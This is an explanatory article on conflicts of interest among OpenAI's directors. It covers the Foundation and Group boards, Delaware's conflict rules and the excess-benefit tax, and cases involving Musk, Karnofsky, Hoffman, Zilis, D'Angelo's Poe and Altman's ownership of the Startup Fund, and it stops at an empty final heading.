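# Conflicts of interest among OpenAI directors

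## OpenAI's boards and the legal duties of a director

A charity controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The charity's directors choose the company's directors, and most of them sit on both boards. Several have also owned, run or invested in other companies that compete with OpenAI, sell to it or buy from it. Such an interest creates a conflict of interest when it could sway a decision the director must make in the organisation's interest. A conflict need not involve wrongdoing. People with long business careers usually have outside interests, and the law mostly governs what they do once a decision involves one.

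### One charity, one business, two boards

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. By 2019 donations alone could not pay for the staff and computing power it wanted, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's article on the board's brief removal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Contracts capped investors' and employees' returns, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge.

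OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On 28 October 2025 it completed a different reorganisation. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally committed to a stated public purpose. The caps on profit were removed and every investor now holds ordinary shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at the time of the change at 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest.

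The Foundation's 26% stake in Group would not normally give it control, but a special class of shares, Class N, gives its board the sole right to appoint Group's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that this right is not exclusive. Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public purpose or sell its material assets.

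The Foundation has eleven directors, counting the appointments that OpenAI had announced by September 2026 and assuming nobody has left. Nine of them are also voting members of the Group board.

| Foundation director | Background | Role on the Group board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Runs the AI startup Sierra; chairs both OpenAI boards | Votes |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Votes |
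| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Votes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist; former head of the Gates Foundation | Votes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Votes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, which BlackRock bought in 2024 | Votes |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | Votes |
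| David Vélez | Founder and head of the digital bank Nubank | Votes |
| Robin Vince | Chairman and chief executive of the custody bank BNY | Votes |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Observes, no vote |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit | Observes, no vote |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. OpenAI was then considering a stock market listing as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI says the boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (Inside Philanthropy, 2026) reports unease among AI watchdog groups because most of the people who are supposed to hold the company to the charity's mission also help run the company.

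Delaware's attorney general required at least two Foundation directors to be off the Group board within a year of the reorganisation. Kolter was the only one until the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. California's version of the condition refers to one "current" Foundation director in addition to Kolter. Read strictly, that means someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano.

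### What counts as a conflict

Suppose a charity runs a science museum, and one of its directors, Ana, owns a roofing firm. When the board has to choose a roofer for the museum, Ana has a conflict of interest. Her duty of loyalty is the legal duty to put the museum's interests and mission ahead of personal gain, so she may not steer the job to her own firm if a competitor offers a better roof for the money.

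If the museum hires Ana's firm, the contract is a related-party transaction, which is any deal between an organisation and one of its directors or officers, or a company in which that person has a significant interest. A corporate opportunity is a business opportunity that belongs to the organisation and a director may not take privately without its consent. Ana would be taking one if a neighbour offered to sell the museum the plot next door and she bought it for herself. Recusal means staying out of the discussion, negotiation or vote on a matter in which one has an interest. Ana would recuse herself by leaving the room while the other directors compared bids.

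Ana's conflict was only potential before the museum's roof leaked. She owned a roofing firm, but the board had no decision to make about the roof. The conflict became actual once the board faced a choice that could make her money. Similarly, an OpenAI director could own a stake in an electricity supplier for years without an actual conflict, then have one as soon as OpenAI starts looking to buy electricity.

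Personal ties can also create conflicts. If the roofing firm belonged to Ana's brother, she would have no financial interest of her own, but the relationship could bias her judgment just as much. Delaware's statute therefore covers a "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other relationship" if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity.

A director does not have a conflict of interest merely because they hold a strong opinion, since boards exist to debate opinions. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, some people attributed the decision to the directors' beliefs about the dangers of AI. The law firm Foley & Lardner, working from press reports, saw no sign that any of those directors stood to gain personally at the organisation's expense. But it said a conflict could have existed if the directors had acted mainly to keep themselves in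 office as a like-minded bloc.

### How the law treats an interested deal

Delaware corporate law governs both boards. Foley & Lardner note that it applies to nonprofits in largely the same way as to ordinary companies, and in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) Delaware's Supreme Court applied standards from business cases to the duties of charity directors. The main provision on conflicted deals is section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law, which dates from 1967. According to a casebook on H2O, a platform for open legal textbooks, the underlying idea is that the decision should be made by people who have nothing at stake, know all the facts and are free to refuse.

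First, every member of the board, or of the committee that will decide, must know the material facts about the director's interest and the deal. Under the current text, in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), those facts include any part the director played in starting or negotiating the deal. Ana would have to reveal that she owns the roofing firm and that she suggested replacing the whole roof.

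A majority of the disinterested directors must then approve the deal, in good faith and without gross negligence. A disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. If most of the directors do not meet that definition, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

A deal with incomplete disclosure or a defective vote can still survive if it is fair to the corporation and its stockholders. Delaware judges look at both the price and how the parties arrived at it. An informed vote of disinterested stockholders can also clear a deal, but this is of little use to a charity, which has no stockholders. Because the statute joins these routes with "or", a deal with full disclosure and a proper vote does not also have to pass a fairness review.

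Before March 2025, section 144 established only that a deal was not void merely because the interested director had attended the meeting or voted, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. Courts still decided separately whether the director had breached a duty. An amendment of 25 March 2025 now protects directors from damages and from court orders based on the conflict if the deal meets the section's conditions. It also applies to earlier deals, except where somebody had already sued by mid-February 2025. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendment on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway* (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026).

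Whether a director counts as disinterested now matters much more, because after a valid vote a judge will not normally ask whether the organisation overpaid. The protection will grow stronger if Group lists its shares. The law presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria. A challenger can overcome that presumption only with substantial and specific facts.

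The protection does not require recusal. It can hold even if the interested director negotiated the deal and voted on it, provided that enough disinterested directors knew this and approved. OpenAI's expectation that directors step aside comes from its own policy, adopted in 2024.

The amended statute leaves gaps that matter for OpenAI. A court can still block or undo a deal that violates the corporation's charter, its bylaws, or an agreement to which it is a party, and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California contains promises about conflicts. Deals between the Foundation and Group also fall under a separate part of section 144, because the Foundation's right to appoint Group's directors makes it a controlling stockholder under the statute. Approval by directors then requires a committee with the power to negotiate and reject the deal. Nine Group directors are also Foundation directors,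 so a committee drawn from them would be bargaining with a board on which its members sit. Under the statute, appointment by an interested party does not by itself disqualify a director, but it is less clear whether sitting on both boards does.

Federal tax law also penalises an "excess benefit", which arises when a public charity gives an insider more than it gets back (Internal Revenue Code, section 4958). Suppose the museum pays Ana's firm $400,000 for a roof worth $300,000. The firm owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $25,000, and must return the $100,000 with interest. If it misses the deadline, it owes a further 200%, or $200,000. Directors who knowingly approved the overpayment share a tax of 10% of the excess, capped at $20,000 per deal.

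A charity can protect itself in advance by having people without a conflict approve the deal, rely on data about comparable prices and record their reasons at the time. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must then presume that the price was reasonable unless it can show otherwise. Recusal does have legal value here, because the insider must stay out of the debate and the vote, though they may answer questions.

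The tax rule, section 4958, covers benefits that a charity passes through an entity it controls, but it treats a company as an insider mainly when insiders hold more than 35% of its voting power. So a director with a 5% stake in a supplier could make a great deal of money from an OpenAI contract without bringing that supplier under the rule.

### Who can enforce a charity director's duties

Stockholders do much to hold a business's directors to their duties, because they can sue them on the company's behalf. OpenAI Group's investors have that option. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too loosely defined to bring a case. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity, and Delaware law makes the state's attorney general their representative.

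California's attorney general also has authority, because state law makes that office responsible for supervising charities that do business or hold assets in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement OpenAI signed before the reorganisation, requires OpenAI to maintain "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in Group's control or mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

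These powers are effective only if an official knows what is going on and chooses to use them. California's attorney general consented to the reorganisation based on information that OpenAI supplied, and reserved all rights in case it proved wrong. Other enforcers are more limited. The IRS can collect the excess-benefit tax. The charity can sue its own director, but only if its board is willing to act against a colleague. Donors can rarely sue over how a charity's directors behave, although Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, took OpenAI to trial in federal court in 2026.

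### Why a good deal for investors can still involve a conflict

Investors in an ordinary company tend to like directors who own shares, because they gain when other stockholders do. By the same reasoning, a benefit that goes to the corporation or to all its stockholders alike is not a material interest under Section 144.

The reasoning fits a charity badly. Suppose a Foundation director personally owns Group shares, and the board must decide whether to hold back a new AI model for three more months of safety testing. Releasing the model immediately would raise the share price, so the director would profit along with other investors and have a private motive to approve the release. Under the California agreement, Foundation directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. On questions of safety and security, Group's directors may consider only the mission,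 not stockholders' financial interests.

A supply contract can raise the same problem less visibly. Suppose a director part-owns a data-centre company that offers OpenAI computing power below the market price. The contract saves investors money and would pass any test of fair price. But if it also commits OpenAI to expanding faster than its safety work can keep up, it may still be bad for the charity, and the director's stake makes them badly placed to judge that.

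OpenAI says its commercial success now supports its mission. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) argues that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares will be worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy. This is true of the Foundation's budget, but it also gives the charity a financial reason to favour growth, even when no director has a personal stake. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

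Before the reorganisation, Foley & Lardner doubted that the law would let OpenAI's directors put humanity's interests above those of investors and employees. The 2025 conditions largely remove that doubt for safety and security. On other matters, the nine people who serve as directors of both Group and the Foundation must still balance the mission against stockholders' returns in their Group role, but must act for the mission in their Foundation role. California's remedy is annual training for everyone who sits on both boards, given by Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

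## Directors with ties to rival AI companies

### Why a stake in a rival is different

Ana's roofing firm created an actual conflict only when the museum needed a roof. If she instead owned part of a commercial science attraction across town, she could have a conflict even if the museum never did business with it. As a director, she would see next year's exhibition plans, the ticket prices under discussion and the salaries of the best curators, all of which her attraction could use. She might also gain when the museum did badly. A director who sells to OpenAI normally wants it to prosper and keep buying, but one who owns part of a rival may profit if OpenAI ships a product late or loses a good researcher.

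Delaware's procedure for approving conflicted deals is of little use when a director has ties to a rival, because there may be no deal to approve. The duty of loyalty still forbids directors from exploiting confidential information, but misuse is hard to prove. A director who has read OpenAI's product plans cannot forget them when planning their own company's products, and may not know which later decisions they influenced.

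Corporate governance specialists disagree about whether recusal is enough. Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School told Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, that directors usually disclose the tie, then recuse themselves when the conflict comes up. Critics, he added, point out that the director still knows too much about both companies. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors, a governance consultancy, doubted that recusal from particular briefings or votes could work, because AI affects every part of a technology company's operations and strategy. Charles Elson, a governance scholar at the University of Delaware, thought that the more two companies compete, the stronger the case for a director to leave one of them.

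David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, gave Meyer the case for such directors. Companies often recruit them because they know the industry well, and California has long favoured the movement of knowledge between companies and refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. A board therefore has to weigh the director's expertise against the risk of misuse, and judge the person's character. That trade-off is reasonable for investors who can sell their shares if it goes wrong, but harder to defend for a charity whose beneficiaries are the public. Minow's objection is also especially strong for OpenAI, because it has no other line of business for a conflicted director to work on.

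Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 after the two companies began competing in smartphones. The statute's thresholds concern the companies' size and the amount of competing sales, not whether they are publicly traded, although Meyer reports that the ban covers only those that are. Section 8 does not stop a director from owning shares in a rival.

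### Elon Musk and Tesla

Musk co-chaired OpenAI's board while running Tesla, which needed the same kind of researchers for its self-driving software. The two organisations' products did not overlap, so they competed mainly for staff. Messages presented at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI appeared to show that he tried to recruit its employees before leaving the board, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). A director is unusually well placed to recruit an organisation's staff because he knows which employees matter most and which are unhappy.

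OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk wanted to build an AGI laboratory inside Tesla. Former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis testified that Musk also considered offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). If Altman had joined the board, he would have had the same conflict of interest as Musk.

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said his departure would remove a potential future conflict as Tesla became more focused on AI. The American Bazaar reports that Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury that Musk announced to 50 or 60 employees at a staff meeting that month that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. Achiam owns more than $10 million of OpenAI equity, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account is consistent with OpenAI's announcement.

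The announcement of Musk's departure did not mention a struggle for control. The founders argued in August and September 2017 over how to pay for computing power, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Musk demanded to be in charge. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zilis called the result a "weird halfway breakup". Tesla gave Musk a real conflict of interest, but it was probably not the only reason he left.

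### Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and joined the board as part of that arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI. Daniela later became an OpenAI executive, so Karnofsky helped oversee the employer of his wife and brother-in-law.

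Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, gave up his OpenAI board seat in 2021. His conflict was serious even if he owned no shares in Anthropic, because his wife was its co-founder and president, and their household stood to become very rich if it succeeded. This is the clearest example among OpenAI's directors of the family relationships that Delaware's statute covers. Recusal could not have solved the conflict, because almost everything OpenAI's board discussed would have interested Anthropic.

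Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, also count Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic as a source of conflict, including for Tasha McCauley, a director until November 2023 whom they connect with Open Philanthropy. This is a much weaker tie, because a person who shares a philanthropic network with a company's backers does not receive its profits.

### Reid Hoffman, Inflection and Microsoft

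Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had three outside roles related to OpenAI's business. He was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that had invested in companies that bought OpenAI's tools. He sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In 2022 he also co-founded Inflection AI, which trained its own language models and made the chatbot Pi.

Hoffman announced his departure on 3 March 2023. His post focused on Greylock's investments in OpenAI customers such as Tome, which made presentation software and paid OpenAI for its models. He wrote that leaving would "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues" (Malay Mail, 2023). NECN also quotes his worry that his seat might look as though it led to "differential economic advancement", meaning that outsiders might suspect Greylock's companies got better treatment than other customers. He added that OpenAI's board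 had been careful to monitor and avoid conflicts up to then.

Eight months later, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account, citing unnamed people who said that Altman had insisted Hoffman leave and that Hoffman was privately unhappy about it. They said the main reason was Inflection, which Hoffman described to others as a company created largely to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Altman did not respond to Semafor, Hoffman declined to comment, and nobody has confirmed this account on the record. Both accounts can be true, since people who agree to resign under pressure often announce it as their own decision.

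Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman should have stayed because he had rare experience of leading boards through a crisis and little reason to leak secrets or sabotage OpenAI. Inflection's failure, the reporter argued, would not have materially affected his wealth or reputation. But even acting in good faith, Hoffman might still have been unable to advise Inflection without drawing on what he had learned at OpenAI.

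Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board arguably mattered more. In early 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and obtained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Hoffman owed a duty of loyalty to both organisations. But the public explanations of his exit from OpenAI's board focused on Greylock's startups and Inflection, and he remained a Microsoft director afterwards.

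Hoffman's departure also shows the risk of removing a conflicted director without finding a replacement. The board shrank from nine members to six during 2023, and Semafor suggests that Hoffman might have had the stature to prevent Altman's removal that November.

### Shivon Zilis and Musk

Zilis began as an unpaid adviser to OpenAI and then worked for Musk at Tesla, SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself from the other founders. According to Wang, she testified in May 2026 that he chose the first option. Altman later invited her onto the board, where she served from 2020 to 2023.

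OpenAI knew when it appointed Zilis that she worked for Musk, but it did not know about the rest of their relationship. Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021, conceived by IVF, and the two agreed to keep his paternity secret. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her that it was about to publish the story, though Brockman testified that he first learned of it from media reports. The board discussed whether she should remain a director and decided that she could. Brockman said he trusted her to manage any conflict.

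The main factual dispute is whether Zilis passed information to Musk while she was a director. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him after joining the board. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said outside court that the relationship put her in a position to pass information to Musk, "which she did", and OPB describes messages that appeared to show her keeping him informed after he left. The exchange about keeping information flowing dates from 2018, before she joined the board, so it does not contradict her testimony. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI wanted to prove that Musk had long known of its plans for a for-profit business, and Zilis still works for Neuralink, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

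Shivon Zilis voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that she acted as Musk's agent, since his lawsuit later called the deal the moment when the other founders "stole the charity". It is clearer that she failed to disclose a conflict of interest. For months her colleagues could not judge it because they did not know it existed.

She left the board around March 2023. Wang ties her departure to Musk's launch of xAI, a direct competitor. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber notes that some commentators attributed it to her children with Musk, but calls that speculation. In either case, xAI changed the significance of her ties to Musk. He had been a former OpenAI director whose car company did some AI research, and in 2023 he became the owner of a rival laboratory.

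### Adam D'Angelo and Poe

D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, founded Quora and joined OpenAI's board in 2018, when Quora was only a question-and-answer site. The conflict arose in February 2023, when Quora launched Poe, an app that gives users access to many companies' chatbots. Two months later, while still on OpenAI's board, D'Angelo told Semafor he expected Poe to become a kind of web browser for AI, offering services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

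Poe is both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. It pays OpenAI and other AI companies to run their models and charges users for subscriptions. Suppose a subscriber pays Poe $20 a month and uses $12 worth of OpenAI's models. If OpenAI cuts its prices to developers by a quarter, Poe keeps another $3. If OpenAI offers the same model free in ChatGPT, the subscriber may cancel. So D'Angelo had a financial interest in what OpenAI charged developers, which models it gave them and how soon, and how good it made ChatGPT. Poe also sells access to the models of OpenAI's rivals, and can do well when one of those overtakes OpenAI's.

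A person looking for one paid chatbot app can choose either Poe or ChatGPT. Fan and Nguyen list Poe as a competing product, and Loeber calls it a significant conflict. Fan and Nguyen also note that D'Angelo has described Poe as more of a collaborator with ChatGPT than a competitor. This is partly true because OpenAI earns revenue from every question that a Poe user puts to one of its models.

The overlap grew on 6 November 2023, when OpenAI used its first developer conference to announce custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users tailor to a particular task by writing instructions instead of code. OpenAI also announced a store where people could publish them. Poe already let users create bots in much the same way, and had recently begun to pay the creators. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led a $75 million investment in Quora in early 2024, said people had by then made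 over a million bots on Poe. It considered the payment programme valuable because creators attract users, who attract more creators. A competing store attached to ChatGPT, which had a far larger audience, threatened this cycle.

Eleven days after the announcement, D'Angelo and three other directors removed Altman.

### Did Poe influence the vote?

Some observers suspected that D'Angelo had acted to protect Poe. They based this on the timing and the size of his interest, but there is a good deal of evidence against it.

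The complaints about Altman predated custom GPTs, and at least one predated Poe's launch. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 without any communication with the board, Khaleej Times reports. She had left the board before the dispute over Altman's removal and owned no part of Quora. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, although she also wanted him to stay. Other former directors criticised his honesty at the same trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman.

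Removing Altman would also have been a poor way to help Poe. OpenAI had already announced custom GPTs, and the directors replaced Altman with Murati, who had been running the company's technology. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Delays Launch Of Custom GPT Store, Here's Why* reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT store to early 2024, but the news came in December, after Altman's return. Poe also depended on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's collapse would have deprived Quora of a major supplier. Murati testified that the firing put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

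D'Angelo then helped negotiate Altman's return. A Bloomberg profile summarised in Ben's Bites' *A profile of Adam D'Angelo, who will remain on OpenAI's board* calls him a key figure in the negotiations. If he had wanted Altman gone for Poe's benefit, he would have had reason to obstruct them.

On the day his return became official, Altman (2023) defended D'Angelo on X, writing that D'Angelo had always been clear with him and the board about the potential conflict, had recused himself "when appropriate" and had even offered to leave. Altman also wrote that Quora was a large customer and that OpenAI had found it helpful to have a customer on the board. This is the best public evidence that D'Angelo disclosed his interest. It is more credible because D'Angelo had just voted to fire Altman, but Altman also had good reason to make peace with one of the three directors now supervising him. Altman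 did not say which decisions D'Angelo had recused himself from.

The evidence makes it unlikely that Poe caused the removal, but it cannot establish D'Angelo's motives, which may have differed from those of the other directors. His vote was necessary for a majority because the board had six members and only three others wanted Altman out.

That arithmetic also complicates the idea that D'Angelo should have recused himself, because on a board of six his absence would have had the same practical effect as a vote to keep Altman. Whether to fire Altman was not directly a question about Poe, and a rule that barred D'Angelo from that decision would have barred him from most of a director's work. If a conflict affects that many decisions, the board realistically has to accept the director with the conflict or find someone else, which is close to Minow's point.

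### Why D'Angelo stayed

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman and Brockman also wanted every director who had voted for the removal to resign, according to *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023), a column by the technology journalist Alex Heath. Under the compromise they accepted, the two men returned to their jobs without their board seats, both sides agreed to an outside investigation, and D'Angelo kept his seat while Toner, McCauley and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, lost theirs.

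Nobody involved has fully explained why D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* called the reasons unclear. The most likely explanation is that he was acceptable to both sides. He had negotiated with Altman's side, but he had also voted to remove Altman, so the departing directors could expect someone who knew their reasons to be on the board when the investigation began.

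The compromise that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI gave Adam D'Angelo more influence. He became one of three directors, with the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, who had recently co-founded the AI company Sierra. The three had to choose new directors and arrange the investigation into Altman's removal. D'Angelo was therefore helping to choose OpenAI's board while his own company competed with ChatGPT, and helping to arrange an investigation into a decision he had taken part in.

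### Poe in 2026

Quora laid off staff in April 2026, according to TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs. D'Angelo told employees that the question-and-answer site was profitable and had been subsidising Poe, which must now pay for its own growth with a smaller team, according to LAFFAZ's *Quora Cuts Staff Across Teams*. The article lists ChatGPT first among the products putting pressure on Poe.

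Poe's decline reduces the amount D'Angelo has at stake, but it does not necessarily weaken his incentive to keep OpenAI's prices low. A price increase would have been a minor problem while Quora covered Poe's losses. Now that Poe has to support itself, an increase would immediately affect its finances.

### Helen Toner's paper

Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute, and had no company of her own. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises believable. One way is to send a costly signal, an action that would hurt anyone who did not mean it. The paper gave Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude as an example and contrasted the delay with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which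 the paper said had added to competitors' sense of urgency.

The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman objected that criticism from a director carries particular weight. Heath heard that Altman was quietly trying to persuade other directors to vote Toner off the board.

The objection is about harm to OpenAI, not about an outside interest, and no one has shown that Toner owned part of Anthropic or expected anything from it. Fan and Nguyen instead identify the outside interest as effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has devoted much attention to the dangers of AI. They argue that Toner, McCauley and Karnofsky all followed it, and mention that Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They think these commitments may have led directors to put personal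 beliefs ahead of OpenAI's interests.

A strong opinion is not in itself a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's charity exists to pursue a belief about AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Given that promise, OpenAI cannot treat praise for a rival as disloyal in itself.

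CSET's funding would be a better basis for the charge that Toner had a conflict of interest. CSET, her employer, began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, which the paper praised. This connection is worth disclosing, but CSET's income did not depend on Anthropic's sales, and it is much less direct than D'Angelo's interest in Quora's profits.

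Toner could still have wronged OpenAI without having a conflict of interest. If the paper had revealed confidential plans, she would have breached her duty even if she had nothing to gain. A board may also reasonably expect its members to raise criticism internally before publishing it, and may decide that a member who does not is a poor director.

Altman had a more direct personal interest in the dispute. As a director, he had a vote on whether Toner stayed on the board, and she was one of the people who could dismiss him.

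## Sam Altman's legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund

While Altman was objecting to Toner's paper, she and other directors had a complaint about him. They had learned in 2023 that he legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invested other people's money. OpenAI says he never stood to profit from it. Whether the arrangement was a conflict of interest depends on the difference between owning a fund, controlling it and having a right to its profits.

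### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is usually a partnership that buys stakes in young companies. Its limited partners, often endowments, pension funds or corporations, put up nearly all the money and have little say in how the fund uses it. The general partner, usually a small company created for the purpose, chooses the investments, signs the contracts and decides when to sell. The people running the fund typically receive a management fee of about 2% a year and about 20% of the profits, called carried interest.

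Suppose limited partners put in $100 million and the fund's investments sell for $250 million. Ignoring fees, the limited partners get back their $100 million plus $120 million of the profit, and the general partner gets the other $30 million. Whoever owns the general partner normally controls the fund and collects that $30 million, so people tend to treat ownership, control and profit as one thing.

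A contract can separate legal ownership of a company from the right to its profits. Suppose Ana's museum wants to open a café, and she registers the company in her own name because that is the quickest way to start. All the profit goes to the museum and Ana makes nothing, but she can hire the manager and sign the lease. If the museum's board dismisses her, it has to ask her to hand over the café.

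Altman owned the fund and was its general partner. The limited partners included Microsoft and the University of Michigan's endowment, which had also invested directly in OpenAI and in Altman's personal venture firm (Mathews, 2023, *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*). OpenAI put no money into the fund, according to NDTV. OpenAI told reporters that Altman had no right to the fund's profits, but it did not say who did in its statements to Axios and Bloomberg in early 2024.

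### From the 2021 launch to the 2024 transfer

OpenAI (2025) confirmed in its reply to Musk's lawsuit that the fund's management company, general partner and main partnership were all formed in July 2021. The fund launched publicly later that year to back other AI startups. By May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments and had invested in companies such as Descript, which makes video-editing software, and Harvey, which makes tools for lawyers.

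In February 2024, Axios found in federal securities filings that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, rather than OpenAI or its nonprofit. This was odd because Altman had once called it a "corporate venture fund", and a company normally owns such a fund and often supplies all the money. The fund also had outside investors, which Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) described as unusual but not unique.

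Two weeks later, *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024) reported that filings showed Altman owning more than 75% of the fund. The figure most likely refers to his ownership of the business that managed the fund, not to a share of the fund's money, because investment advisers report their own owners to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They report ownership in bands, and the highest band is 75% or more.

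A filing of 29 March 2024 transferred control of the fund to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021, and Altman stopped being a general partner. Hathaway had already led the fund's investments in Harvey and the language-learning app Speak, according to Quartz. But Altman's role had been more than nominal, since he raised the fund's money from outside investors and made investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024).

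By the time of the transfer, the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. That is $150 million more than investors had committed a year earlier. If the whole difference was a gain on investments, a general partner on the usual terms could expect about $30 million of it, but OpenAI said Altman would not profit.

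### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told Axios that it had wanted to start quickly and that, because of its structure, the easiest way was to put the fund "in Sam's name". It had always meant this to be temporary. A spokesman told Massa and Galpotthawela that Altman had invested none of his own money and would not share in the gains.

Altman testified at the 2026 trial that he never received money from the fund, and that he held the general partner's role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said that giving the role to anyone else on the team would have had adverse tax consequences.

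The two explanations are compatible. Speed could explain why OpenAI did not set up a more elaborate structure, and tax could explain why it chose Altman over another executive, but neither explains why he would not have told the board.

The arrangement, described as temporary, lasted two years and eight months. When Axios asked about the delay, OpenAI said that it might need to re-examine its governance first and that its priority was to establish a new board. It appointed three new directors on 8 March 2024 and the transfer followed three weeks later, which is consistent with that explanation. Press attention may also have sped up the transfer.

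The arrangement was risky even if Altman earned nothing from it. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, he remained the legal owner of a fund bearing OpenAI's name. Axios asked whether he could have kept the fund if he had not been reinstated, and whether any contract would have prevented that. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract.

### The directors' complaint

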